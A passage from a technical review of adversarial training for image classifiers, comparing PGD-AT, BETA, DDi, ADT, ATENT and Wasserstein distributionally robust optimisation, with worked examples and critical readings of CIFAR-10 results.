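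The remedies that Rice and colleagues tried support this reading, because a shortage of images would explain the results better than a shortage of adversarial examples per image. With a ResNet-18, a smaller network, early stopping reached 53.1 per cent, using 1,000 held-back training images to decide when to stop. Without early stopping, penalties on large weights gave at most 47.0 per cent, blanking out a patch of each image gave 51.2, and training on blends of two images gave 50.9. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and peak accuracy was lower. Wider networks had higher accuracy both at the peak and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by another classifier, the best network reached 59.8 per cent, although accuracy swung widely from one pass through the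 data to the next.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation. In the standard formulation, the attacker maximises the same cross-entropy that the trainer minimises, although both are ultimately concerned with whether the network makes an error. Suitably scaled, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the trainer can reduce the error by lowering it, but the attacker can raise it without causing any error.

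Suppose there are three classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two classes 0.30 each. The second gives the correct class 0.45, one wrong class 0.50 and the remaining class 0.05. The cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first, which leaves the prediction correct.

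Their alternative, BETA ("best targeted attack"), changes the attacker's objective. For each wrong class, the attack searches for the perturbation that raises that class's logit furthest above the correct one. The trainer then lowers the cross-entropy on the most successful of these perturbations. Cevher's lecture slides on this work, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show learning curves on CIFAR-10 in which PGD-AT overfits and BETA does not.

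BETA still trains on one adversarial example per image, so if the result holds, the one-to-one mapping is not enough by itself to cause robust overfitting. However, BETA runs nine attacks on every CIFAR-10 image to find that example, so it searches the perturbation ball more thoroughly than PGD-AT does. The curves also rely on PGD-20, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

Training on many adversarial examples may also reduce robust overfitting. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty-Aware Distributional Adversarial Training*, Dong, Qu and colleagues (2024) proposed UAD-AT, which trains on a distribution of altered features for each image. They later revised it as EvoUAD-AT, which selects those features by evolutionary search. Over 200 passes through CIFAR-10, PGD-AT overfitted badly, while their method overfitted much less. They suggest that the varied features act like additional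 data. That is plausible, since extra images helped in Rice and colleagues' experiments, but the method also changes the training loss in other ways, and the curves don't show which change reduced the overfitting.

### When one maximiser gives a wrong direction

The usual justification for training on one adversarial example per input is too strong. Mądry and colleagues relied on a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a small step against the weight gradient at one loss-maximising perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that the corollary can fail when several perturbations tie for the maximum.

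Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss on one image and $S^*(\theta)$ for the set of all perturbations that attain it. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which $\phi$ changes when the weights move in a direction $\gamma$ of length 1:

$$D_\gamma \phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \big\langle \gamma,\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \big\rangle$$

Because the right-hand side takes a maximum, a direction is sure to lower the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at every tied perturbation. If there is just one maximiser, the formula reduces to the ordinary gradient at that point and the corollary holds.

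Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations of the same input, A and B, give equal loss but have weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of 0.1 against the gradient at A changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.2). This changes the loss at A by $-0.1 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = -0.5$ and the loss at B by $-0.1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = +0.3$. The step lowers the loss on the example used for training but raises the worst-case loss by 0.3. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step of 0.1 against it lowers both losses by 0.1.

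A smaller learning rate does not help. A step of 0.01 against the gradient at A lowers the loss at A by 0.05 and raises the loss at B by 0.03.

Cevher uses an even simpler case, with one weight $\theta$, a perturbation $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the loss $\theta\delta$. At $\theta = 0$ every perturbation gives a loss of zero, so all of them are maximisers. The gradient at $\delta = 1$ is 1, so a gradient descent step would make $\theta$ negative. But the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, so any move away from $\theta = 0$ raises it.

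A step against the plain average of the gradients can also raise the loss at one of the points. If the gradients at A and B are (1, 4) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 1.5), and a step of 0.1 against it lowers the loss at A by 0.7 but raises the loss at B by 0.05. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give (1, 0) instead, and the same size of step against that lowers both losses by 0.1. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) shows that, for convex losses, the generalised gradients of the worst-case loss are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the maximisers. The direction of steepest descent is opposite the shortest of these vectors. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), generates several adversarial examples for an image and computes the best weights for combining their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*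 (2024), which describes DDi for language tasks, attributes the flaw in standard training to its reliance on a single adversarial example.

#### How much does this matter in practice?

Exact ties are unlikely in a deep network, but near ties seem common. Cevher shows perturbations of the same sample, found from different starting points, that stay well apart but have similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had found. In the example with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), suppose the loss is 1.00 at A and 0.95 at B. A is now the only maximiser, so the corollary applies, but only for small enough steps. A step of 0.005 against the gradient at A changes the losses at A and B to 0.975 and 0.965, so the worst-case loss falls. A step of 0.1 changes them to 0.50 and 1.25, so the worst-case loss rises.

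Later updates may undo much of this harm. After the step of 0.1, B has the higher loss, so a good attack will probably find B next time. That next step lowers the loss at B by 0.5 and raises the loss at A by 0.3. Over the two steps each loss falls by 0.2, as it would after two steps against the average. Real losses are not linear, but this may partly explain why PGD-AT works as well as it does.

Experimental results for DDi are mixed. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training and that training was more stable than with PGD. The faster rise came in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features using the current batch's statistics. PGD training still did better in networks with batch normalisation and the usual ReLU activations, which output zero for any negative input, and Latorre and colleagues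 say that current theory cannot explain why. Most published comparisons use ResNets, which normally have both. The mathematical point is sound, but nobody has yet shown that such networks lose much robustness because of it.

A different problem arises when the attack does not find a maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a suboptimal perturbation is zero, so training stops although the worst-case loss could still fall. A better search would fix this with a single adversarial example per input, so the problem does not justify training on many.

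A wrong descent direction should also make the loss on attacked training images hard to lower. In robust overfitting, that loss falls steadily and the failure appears only on test images, so the descent-direction argument does not explain robust overfitting.

### Feature variance and gradient norm

Dong, Qu and colleagues hypothesise that training on one adversarial counterpart per image overfits the network to those counterparts, and that a mismatch between clean and adversarial features makes the problem worse. To test this, they measured feature variance and the norm of the input gradient on clean and attacked images. Feature variance describes how much the values in each channel of an intermediate layer vary across positions in the image. The norm of the input gradient describes how steeply the loss changes with the pixel values. In a network trained with PGD-AT, both rose as the attack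 radius grew.

At a radius of 8/255, attacking the images raised the feature variance by 18.5 per cent in networks trained with TRADES and by 14.3 per cent in those trained with EvoUAD-AT. The gradient norm rose by 90.6 and 75.3 per cent respectively. Both increases were smaller under EvoUAD-AT at all four radii tested, and EvoUAD-AT had the higher robust accuracy.

The correlation does not establish that using one example per image was the cause, partly because the gradient norm depends on how wrong the network is. With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, the norm of the input gradient equals $(1 - p_y)$ times the norm of the gradient of the logit gap. If an attack lowers $p_y$ from 0.80 to 0.62, $1 - p_y$ rises by 90 per cent, from 0.20 to 0.38. If the attack lowers $p_y$ only to 0.65, it rises by 75 per cent. Two networks that differ only in how far their confidence falls under attack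 can therefore show a contrast about as large as the one Dong, Qu and colleagues report. Any method that makes a network more robust would tend to reduce this measure, whatever the reason for the added robustness.

The paper's own data fit this reading. Moving images in the direction that lowers the loss raised accuracy in the half of the images with the higher clean loss, while feature variance and gradient norm fell. Both measures seem to rise and fall with the loss, as we would expect if they were symptoms.

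EvoUAD-AT also includes one loss term that matches feature statistics and another that matches input gradients. These terms should reduce the shifts in both quantities whether or not the shifts caused the weakness. The percentages are also relative to different starting values, so the network with the smaller percentage rise could still have the larger gradient under attack. For example, a 75 per cent rise from 0.30 gives 0.53, while a 91 per cent rise from 0.20 gives only 0.38.

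A better test would change only the number of adversarial examples per image. Dong and colleagues came closest to this by running the attack from several random starts for each CIFAR-10 image. AutoAttack accuracy was 48.9 per cent for the TRADES baseline, 49.2 with three starts, 49.8 with five, 50.4 with ten and 50.6 with 15. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82.5 to 85.1 per cent with 15 starts. The steady increase suggests that more points help modestly, though at nearly 13 times the training time. However, the method used the samples to estimate how much the feature statistics vary and then trained on features altered to match, rather than simply training on 15 attacked images instead of one. The step from the baseline to three starts therefore combines two changes, so the gain from three starts to 15, about 1.3 points, is a cleaner estimate of what extra samples contribute.

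### Too few points or too narrow a set?

All of these arguments concern perturbations allowed during training, but the largest failures occur outside that set. If training limits each pixel change to 8/255, the network is never trained on a larger change, even with a thousand sampled perturbations. Extra samples can make the network more reliable within that limit, but any effect beyond it depends on how the network extrapolates.

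The explanations lead to different predictions for the three senses of "attack type".

| Explanation | Another algorithm, same threat model | Another norm or a larger radius | Another kind of change, such as rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the attack's pattern | Clear drop compared with the training attack | Drop that more varied points might reduce | No definite prediction |
| Overfitting to the training images | Low test accuracy, but equally so under the training attack | Lower accuracy on new images | Lower accuracy on new images |
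| Wrong update direction | Low accuracy, also under the training attack | No definite prediction | No definite prediction |
| Sensitive features and gradients | Lower accuracy under any strong attack | Lower accuracy, mainly just outside the ball | Little effect if the change is large |
| Set too narrow | No drop | Drop that more points inside the ball need not reduce | Drop, often a large one |

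For PGD-AT, the measurements fit the last row best. Changing the attack algorithm within the ball lowered accuracy only slightly, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network lost most of its accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks and under rotations and shifts. Adding rotations and shifts to the training attacks, which widens the perturbation set, largely removed the weakness to them.

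However, a narrow perturbation set cannot fully explain the poor generalisation. It does not explain why BETA and EvoUAD-AT suffer less from robust overfitting than PGD-AT, because robust overfitting occurs inside the ball. It also does not explain why some robustness carries over to attacks outside the set, as it did from $\ell_2$ training to warps and simulated snow in Kang and colleagues' experiments. If a network can extrapolate that far, a better choice of points inside the ball might help it extrapolate further.

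Dong, Qu and colleagues trained UAD-AT and TRADES at 8/255 and attacked both at a range of radii. UAD-AT was more robust at radii up to about 14/255, but TRADES was ahead at 16/255. They consider perturbations that large less relevant because they are visible. This single comparison is consistent with the idea that training on a distribution improves robustness inside the ball and in a margin around it, but not generally at larger radii.

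Even this comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of using more examples from the effect of allowing a wider set of perturbations. UAD-AT alters features in an intermediate layer, and the altered features may not correspond to any image within 8/255 of the original. The method may therefore widen the set as it adds examples. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary the number of examples within a fixed pixel ball, then vary the ball's radius while keeping the number of examples fixed.

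## If the worst case is a single point, what can a distribution add?

An adversarial distribution assigns a probability to each perturbation that the threat model allows for one image. The average loss over this distribution cannot exceed the loss from the worst single perturbation. If training on the distribution helps, it must make the network easier to optimise or make its robustness carry over better to new images and attacks.

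### Why the worst distribution collapses onto a point

Fix the network's weights and write $L(\delta)$ for the loss at perturbation $\delta$, and $L^*$ for the highest loss anywhere in the allowed set $S$. For every distribution $p$ on $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}[L(\delta)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}[L^*] \;=\; L^*$$

and a distribution that puts all its probability on one maximiser reaches this bound, so

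$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}[L(\delta)] \;=\; L^* \;=\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\delta).$$

If one perturbation has the highest loss, the distribution that maximizes expected loss puts all its probability there. If several tie, it can divide the probability in any proportion, but only among them. Dong and colleagues state this result in their 2020 paper on adversarial distributional training (ADT) and conclude that, without a further term, ADT would reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

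The proof assumes that the attacker chooses after seeing the weights. Randomising can help an attacker who has to choose first. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta$, with the weight $\theta$ and the perturbation $\delta$ both between −1 and 1. If the attacker commits to $\delta = 1$, the trainer can choose $\theta = -1$, for a loss of −1. If the attacker instead picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average loss is 0 whatever the trainer does. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) studies the more general game, in which the trainer may also randomise over classifiers.

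Adversarial training lies between the two cases. The attack uses the current weights, but the trainer then updates them by a finite step before the attack runs again. A perturbation that was harmless before the step may be the worst one after it, and a distribution can account for several such perturbations at once.

### Entropy keeps the distribution spread out

To stop the collapse, one can reward the distribution for its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. For a finite list of perturbations with losses $L_1, \dots, L_m$, the attacker then solves

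$$\max_{p}\; \sum_i p_i L_i + \lambda H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the value of spread relative to loss. Since the probabilities must sum to one, we add a multiplier $\nu$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero:

$$L_i - \lambda(\log p_i + 1) - \nu = 0.$$

So $\log p_i$ equals $L_i/\lambda$ plus a constant that is the same for every $i$, and therefore

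$$p_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\lambda}}.$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximiser. On a continuous set such as the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the probability density is likewise proportional to $e^{L(\delta)/\lambda}$.

Take three perturbations with losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1.

| $\lambda$ | Weight at loss 2.0 | Weight at loss 1.9 | Weight at loss 0.1 | Expected loss |
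|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the attacker achieves nearly the maximum loss, and the network trains on the near-worst perturbation as well as the worst. At $\lambda = 10$, almost a third of the training goes to a perturbation that does hardly any harm.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same trick to classes instead of perturbations, assigning weights to the wrong classes that an attack might target. Without an entropy term, all the weight goes to the class where the attack is most successful. Adding the term again gives the weights a closed form.

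#### How this helps with near ties

The earlier example of a near tie shows how a distribution might help optimisation. Perturbations A and B had losses of 1.00 and 0.95 and weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), and a step of 0.1 against the gradient at A alone raised the worst-case loss to 1.25. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponential rule gives A a weight of 0.62 and B a weight of 0.38, so the combined gradient is about (1, 0.49). A step of 0.1 against this gradient lowers the loss at A to 0.80 and the loss at B to just under 0.95, so the worst-case loss falls from 1.00 to just under 0.95.

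With $\lambda = 0.01$, A's weight is above 0.99 and the worst-case loss rises to 1.24, almost as high as with A alone. The entropy weight $\lambda$ therefore has to be comparable to the gaps between nearly tied losses. If it is much smaller, the distribution puts almost all its weight on one point.

The value of $\lambda$ can also be too large, and this risk grows with the number of perturbations. Suppose that 1,000 perturbations, rather than one, had a loss of 0.1 in the three-loss example. Together they would take about 99 per cent of the probability at $\lambda = 1$, but still almost none at $\lambda = 0.1$. A ball in 3,072 dimensions contains far more weak perturbations than very harmful ones, so a value of $\lambda$ that looks modest in a small example can let the weak ones dominate the loss on a real image.

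### Adversarial distributional training

ADT puts the entropy term into the min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{p(\delta_i)} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{p(\delta_i)}\big[L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)\big] + \lambda H\big(p(\delta_i)\big) \Big\}$$

ADT gives each training image its own distribution, which lies entirely inside the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball. This differs from methods that let the adversary shift the distribution of the whole dataset, and from UAD-AT, in which Dong, Qu and colleagues model adversarial variation in the network's features.

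The training loop has the same two stages as PGD-AT. For each batch, ADT holds the weights fixed and adjusts the distribution around every image to raise the expression in braces. It then holds the distributions fixed and updates the weights to lower the expected loss under them. Dong and colleagues justify this order with a version of Danskin's theorem for distributions, which requires densities that are bounded and do not vary too abruptly. This requirement rules out point masses.

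Searching over all distributions on the ball is impossible, so ADT uses a family of distributions described by a few parameters. Dong and colleagues propose three versions.

#### The explicit version

The explicit version describes each pixel value's perturbation by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \tanh(\mu + \sigma r), \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

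The hyperbolic tangent maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the result stays within the radius $\epsilon$. With a radius of eight brightness steps, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, the middle draw ($r = 0$) moves the value by 3.7 steps, and draws one standard deviation below and above it move the value by 1.6 and 5.3 steps. Because the randomness enters only through $r$, the perturbation is a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and backpropagation can compute how to change both to raise the objective. ADT draws five values of $r$ per image, averages the gradients, takes a step, and repeats this seven times.

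Each pixel value in this family varies independently of the others, which is a limitation that matters for the collapse argument. In the two-pixel example of PGD, the loss was 0.9 at the two opposite corners where both pixels move the same way, and 0.1 at the other two. The exact exponential distribution would put equal probability near both high-loss corners. Independent pixels can't do that without putting just as much probability near the low-loss corners, so for a small $\lambda$ the best explicit distribution concentrates around one high-loss corner. Its mirror image around the opposite corner is just as good, so the entropy term doesn't break the tie as it was supposed to.

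The published entropy weight, $\lambda = 0.01$, is also hard to take literally. The entropy sums a term for each of the 3,072 values, so halving the spread of every value lowers it by $3072 \times \log 2 \approx 2129$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, this reduces the attacker's objective by about 21, many times any possible gain in cross-entropy. The attack would therefore be close to uniform noise, which is weak. The trained networks are robust, so the effective weight was presumably much smaller, as it would be if the code averaged over pixel values.

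#### The amortised and implicit versions

The explicit version fits a new distribution to every image in every batch. The amortised version trains a generator network to produce $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the image. The generator also receives two loss gradients from the classifier, one at the clean image and one at its FGSM example, because using the image alone gave poor results in earlier work. The two networks train at the same time, with the classifier lowering the objective and the generator raising it. What the generator learns from one image can help it with later ones.

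In the implicit version, the generator takes the image, the two gradients and a vector of random numbers, and outputs a perturbation. Such a generator can in principle represent both bad corners at once, but it gives no formula for the density, so nobody can compute the entropy exactly. Dong and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound on the entropy, using a second network trained to recover the random numbers from the perturbation. If the generator returns the same perturbation whatever the random numbers are, the second network cannot recover them and the bound is low.

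| Method | Classifier gradients per image before the weight update | Time per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, seven steps | 7 | 1 |
| Explicit ADT | 35 (seven steps, five samples each) | nearly 5 |
| Amortised explicit ADT | 2, as inputs to the generator | little more than 1/2 |
| Implicit ADT | 2, as inputs to the generator | little more than 1/2 |

Like PGD-AT, the two faster versions use only one perturbation per image for each update. They draw it from a learned distribution with a reward for spread, whereas PGD-AT finds it through a search that stops at a local maximum.

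### What ADT gains over PGD-AT

Dong and colleagues first compared the methods on a wide residual network. They stopped training one pass after the first cut in the learning rate, before robust overfitting could affect the results much. They later repeated the comparison on a larger network with the settings of Rice and colleagues, which give a stronger PGD-AT baseline. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. "All six" is again the share of images on which the network withstands all six white-box attacks.

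| Training | Clean, original | PGD-100, original | All six, original | Clean, tuned | PGD-100, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.91 | 49.40 | 48.26 | 86.41 | 54.20 |
| Explicit ADT | 86.89 | 51.69 | 50.56 | 86.49 | 55.01 |
| Amortised explicit ADT | 87.82 | 51.26 | 50.04 | 87.27 | 54.58 |
| Implicit ADT | 88.00 | 51.23 | 49.81 | 87.38 | 54.43 |

Under the original settings, the explicit version gained 2.3 points of robust accuracy and lost no clean accuracy. Its lead on the combined test was 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points on SVHN at a radius of 4/255. Replacing the single perturbation in the TRADES loss with an explicit distribution, at $\beta = 6$, also raised accuracy on the combined test from 52.6 to 54.2 and clean accuracy from 84.0 to 84.7.

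Dong and colleagues added the tuned comparison after a reviewer objected that their PGD-AT baseline was well below what others had reported. With the better baseline, the explicit version's lead under PGD-100 shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.8. The meta-reviewer judged that the new comparison had answered the criticism. ADT still leads, but the larger network and better settings together added 4.8 points to PGD-AT, six times what ADT adds on top. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found a similar sensitivity. Two sets of training choices that look nearly interchangeable, differing in weight decay, how PGD starts and the batch normalisation mode during the attack, gave robust accuracies about 5 points apart.

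Across three repeated runs under the original settings, accuracy under PGD-100 had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. If the tuned networks vary as much, the explicit version's lead of 0.8 points is probably real, but the faster versions' leads of 0.4 and 0.2 could be chance. The faster versions still keep nearly a point more clean accuracy than PGD-AT and took roughly half the training time in the original experiments, which may be the more useful result in practice.

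#### Where the gain comes from

The collapse argument implies that ADT's distributions should not be a stronger attack than PGD, and the measurements are consistent with this. Dong and colleagues used the explicit distribution to attack the PGD-AT network, with 20 steps and ten samples per step. Accuracy was 49.97 per cent, against 50.03 under PGD-20, which needs a tenth as many gradients. Perturbations from the amortised and implicit generators were slightly weaker, at 50.5 and 50.4 per cent. The gap was larger on an undefended network, which kept 9 to 10 per cent accuracy under the generators' attacks and none under PGD.

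A comparison with L2L, a method from Chen and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the role of the distribution. L2L also trains a generator alongside the classifier, but its generator returns one perturbation per image and is not rewarded for spread. With the same classifier and generator architectures, L2L reached 47.1 per cent accuracy under PGD-100, while the amortised explicit version of ADT reached 51.3 per cent. Clean accuracy was about the same. Dong and colleagues could not reproduce L2L's published results and trained it with their own settings, so L2L might have scored higher with better settings.

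They also varied $\lambda$ in the amortised version, from 0 to 1. Robustness generally improved as $\lambda$ and the entropy rose, then fell when $\lambda$ became too large, which fits the trade-off in the three-loss example. One reviewer thought the results at $\lambda = 0$ were comparable with the rest and wondered whether an amortised generator collapses at all, since it has to work for every image at once. The explicit version would have been a better test, because it fits each image separately. At $\lambda = 0$ the network scored about 50 per cent, much like PGD-AT, and the best setting scored about two points higher. The entropy term can therefore account for most of the original gain, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the smaller gain over the tuned baseline.

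Dong and colleagues attribute the gain to a flatter loss around each image. A network that has to do well on a spread of perturbations can't leave a sharp rise in loss between them. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix with respect to the pixels, over 1,000 test images. On their poster, the average is 1.83 for ordinary training, 0.0242 for PGD-AT and 0.0180 for explicit ADT. The spread between images is several times larger than the gap between PGD-AT and ADT, though with 1,000 images the averages probably do differ. PGD-AT already removes almost all of the sharpness, so ADT had little left to remove. Lower curvature could also be a result of better robustness rather than its cause.

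Another objection in the reviews was to the claim that ADT generalises across attacks. A reviewer noted that ADT also trains on a single attack, though one that operates on distributions. The robustness of PGD-AT already transferred well between attack algorithms, and ADT raised robust accuracy by similar amounts under each of the strong attacks. These gains show better robustness within the ball but give little sign of better transfer between algorithms.

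### ATENT: sampling from the exponential distribution

ADT fits a convenient family of distributions to the objective. One could instead draw samples from the exponential distribution itself, which is the idea behind ATENT (adversarial training with entropy), the method of Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*. The basic version is for $\ell_2$ attacks and samples altered images $x'$ from

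$$p(x') \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(L(x') - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big),$$

with probability zero wherever the loss exceeds a fixed ceiling. This is the same exponential form with $\lambda = 1$, except that a penalty on distance replaces the hard edge of the ball. A large $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to the clean image $x$.

To draw the samples, ATENT uses Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with added noise:

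$$x'_{k+1} = x'_k + \eta\big[\nabla L(x'_k) + \gamma\,(x - x'_k)\big] + \sqrt{2\eta}\; s\, z_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $z_k$ is standard Gaussian noise and $s$ scales that noise. The gradient moves the image towards high loss, the second term in the brackets moves it back towards $x$, and the noise keeps it from settling at one point. With $s = 1$ and many small steps, the fraction of steps that land in each region is about equal to that region's probability under the exponential distribution.

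For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the natural penalty is on the largest change to any pixel value. But its gradient reduces only one value's change at a time, and training with this penalty failed to converge. Jagatap and colleagues instead dropped the penalty and clipped the perturbation at the last step, which makes the procedure similar to PGD.

Their CIFAR-10 settings, ten steps with $\eta = 0.007$ and $s = 0.001$, bring it closer still. The noise from all ten steps moves a pixel value by only about a tenth of a brightness level, while the ball has a radius of eight levels. In Langevin dynamics, scaling the noise by $s$ changes the target from $e^{L}$ to $e^{L/s^2}$, so $s = 0.001$ corresponds to $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, at which the exponential distribution is practically a point. Full-scale noise would not have worked either, because each step would have moved a typical value by about 30 levels.

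ATENT then trains on a running average of the losses along the sequence, in which the newest sample counts for 90 per cent and the one before it for 9 per cent. So although the theory describes an average over a distribution, each weight update depends almost entirely on the end point of one noisy ascent. The random starting point probably adds more variety than the sampling, and PGD-AT also starts at random. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training* (2022) observes that, conversely, PGD can be viewed as a biased sampler of a distribution defined by the network.

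ATENT is closely related to PGD-AT and, as one would expect, performs about as well. A wide residual network trained with ATENT reached 85.67 per cent clean accuracy and 57.23 per cent accuracy under PGD-20. Jagatap and colleagues compare the PGD-20 result with 56.6 per cent for TRADES and 56.8 per cent for PGD-AT with early stopping. But Rice and colleagues' best PGD-AT network of the same architecture had reached 57.7 per cent under a 20-step attack, so ATENT shows no clear gain over a well-tuned baseline. Training with ATENT takes about as much computation as PGD-AT.

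ATENT did not prevent robust overfitting. Robust test accuracy rose sharply after the first cut in the learning rate, then immediately began to fall. Jagatap and colleagues report the peak accuracy, which is slightly optimistic if they used the test images to choose the stopping point. ATENT was also a weaker attack than PGD. When each attack took 20 steps at 8/255, the ATENT-trained network was 59.7 per cent accurate against ATENT and 57.2 per cent accurate against PGD. At 12/255 the gap widened to eight points.

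### Results under AutoAttack

Neither paper reports accuracy under AutoAttack. For ADT, the nearest substitute is the combined test with six attacks, which includes a demanding attack on the network's features that tries 200 target images for each test image. The black-box attack SPSA reduced accuracy less than PGD did for all three ADT networks, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain their scores. Under SPSA's strongest setting, the explicit version's accuracy was 56.3 per cent, about two points above PGD-AT's.

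Those tests cover the networks from the original comparison, but against the tuned baseline, Dong and colleagues report only PGD with 10, 20 and 100 steps. In the original comparison, the explicit version's lead on CIFAR-10 was the same under the combined test as under PGD-100. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the lead was 0.6 to 0.7 points smaller under the combined test, a drop that would nearly erase a lead of 0.8 points.

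The evidence for ATENT is weaker. Besides PGD-20, Jagatap and colleagues used DeepFool, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label, and a CW attack. They report 62.3 per cent for ATENT and 62.7 for TRADES under CW, well above the same networks' scores under PGD-20. Dong and colleagues' own TRADES network scored lower under CW (53.6 per cent) than under PGD-20 (56.1). The CW attack in the ATENT comparison was therefore probably weak, and AutoAttack, which includes a stronger attack on the gaps between logits, could lower ATENT's score by several points.

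For comparison, the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard for this threat model has 93.7 per cent clean accuracy and 73.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses a much larger network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

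## What changes when the adversary may shift the whole data distribution?

ADT replaces one perturbation per image with a distribution over many, but each image still has its own radius. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) limits only how far the dataset moves overall, so the adversary can leave some images almost untouched and change others by more than the usual 8/255.

### Wasserstein balls

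Let $P$ be the distribution of labelled images, in practice the training set with equal probability on every example. DRO looks for weights that do well on the worst distribution $Q$ near $P$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, W_p(P,Q) \le \delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The $p$-Wasserstein distance $W_p$ is the cost of the cheapest way to turn $P$ into $Q$ by moving probability:

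$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big( \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z') \sim \pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big] \Big)^{1/p}$$

A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability travels from each labelled image $z$ to each $z'$. The distance $d$ is the norm of the pixel difference, or infinity if the labels differ, so the adversary can alter images but not their labels. If it moves the $i$-th of $n$ images by a distance $d_i$, the new dataset lies in the ball as long as

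$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le \delta.$$

With $p = 1$ this limits the mean movement, and with $p = 2$ the root mean square. As $p$ grows, the longest movements count for more, and at $p = \infty$ the left-hand side is the largest $d_i$. No image may then move further than $\delta$, which is the threat model of PGD-AT. Staib and Jegelka (2017) made this connection in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*.

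An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so the ball for any finite $p$ contains every point-wise attack of radius $\delta$, along with other attacks. Suppose two inputs lie 0.2 and 1.6 from the decision boundary. A point-wise adversary with a budget of 1 can push only the first across. With $p = 1$ and the same budget, the adversary can push both across, because the mean movement is $(0.2 + 1.6)/2 = 0.9$. With $p = 2$ it cannot, because the root mean square movement is 1.14. A larger $p$ penalises long moves more heavily, so the adversary gains less from shifting its budget between inputs.

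### Putting a price on movement

Searching over all distributions in the ball looks hopeless, but duality turns the problem into a separate search for each image. For $p = 1$,

$$\sup_{Q:\, W_1(P,Q) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\delta + \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{x'} \big( L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda\, d(x', x) \big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of movement, and it is the same for every image. In the two-input example, suppose the mean movement budget is 0.5 and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Flipping the first input uses 0.1 of the budget. Flipping the second would use 0.8, but the remaining 0.4 is only enough for half of that, so $Q$ places half of the second input's probability across the boundary. The worst error rate is 75 per cent. The corresponding $\lambda$ is 0.625, at which the penalty for moving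 the second input by 1.6 equals the adversary's gain of 1.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the price and give up choosing the radius in advance. Writing the price as $\gamma$ and the cost of movement as $c$, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{x'} \big( L(\theta, x', y) - \gamma\, c(x', x) \big)\Big].$$

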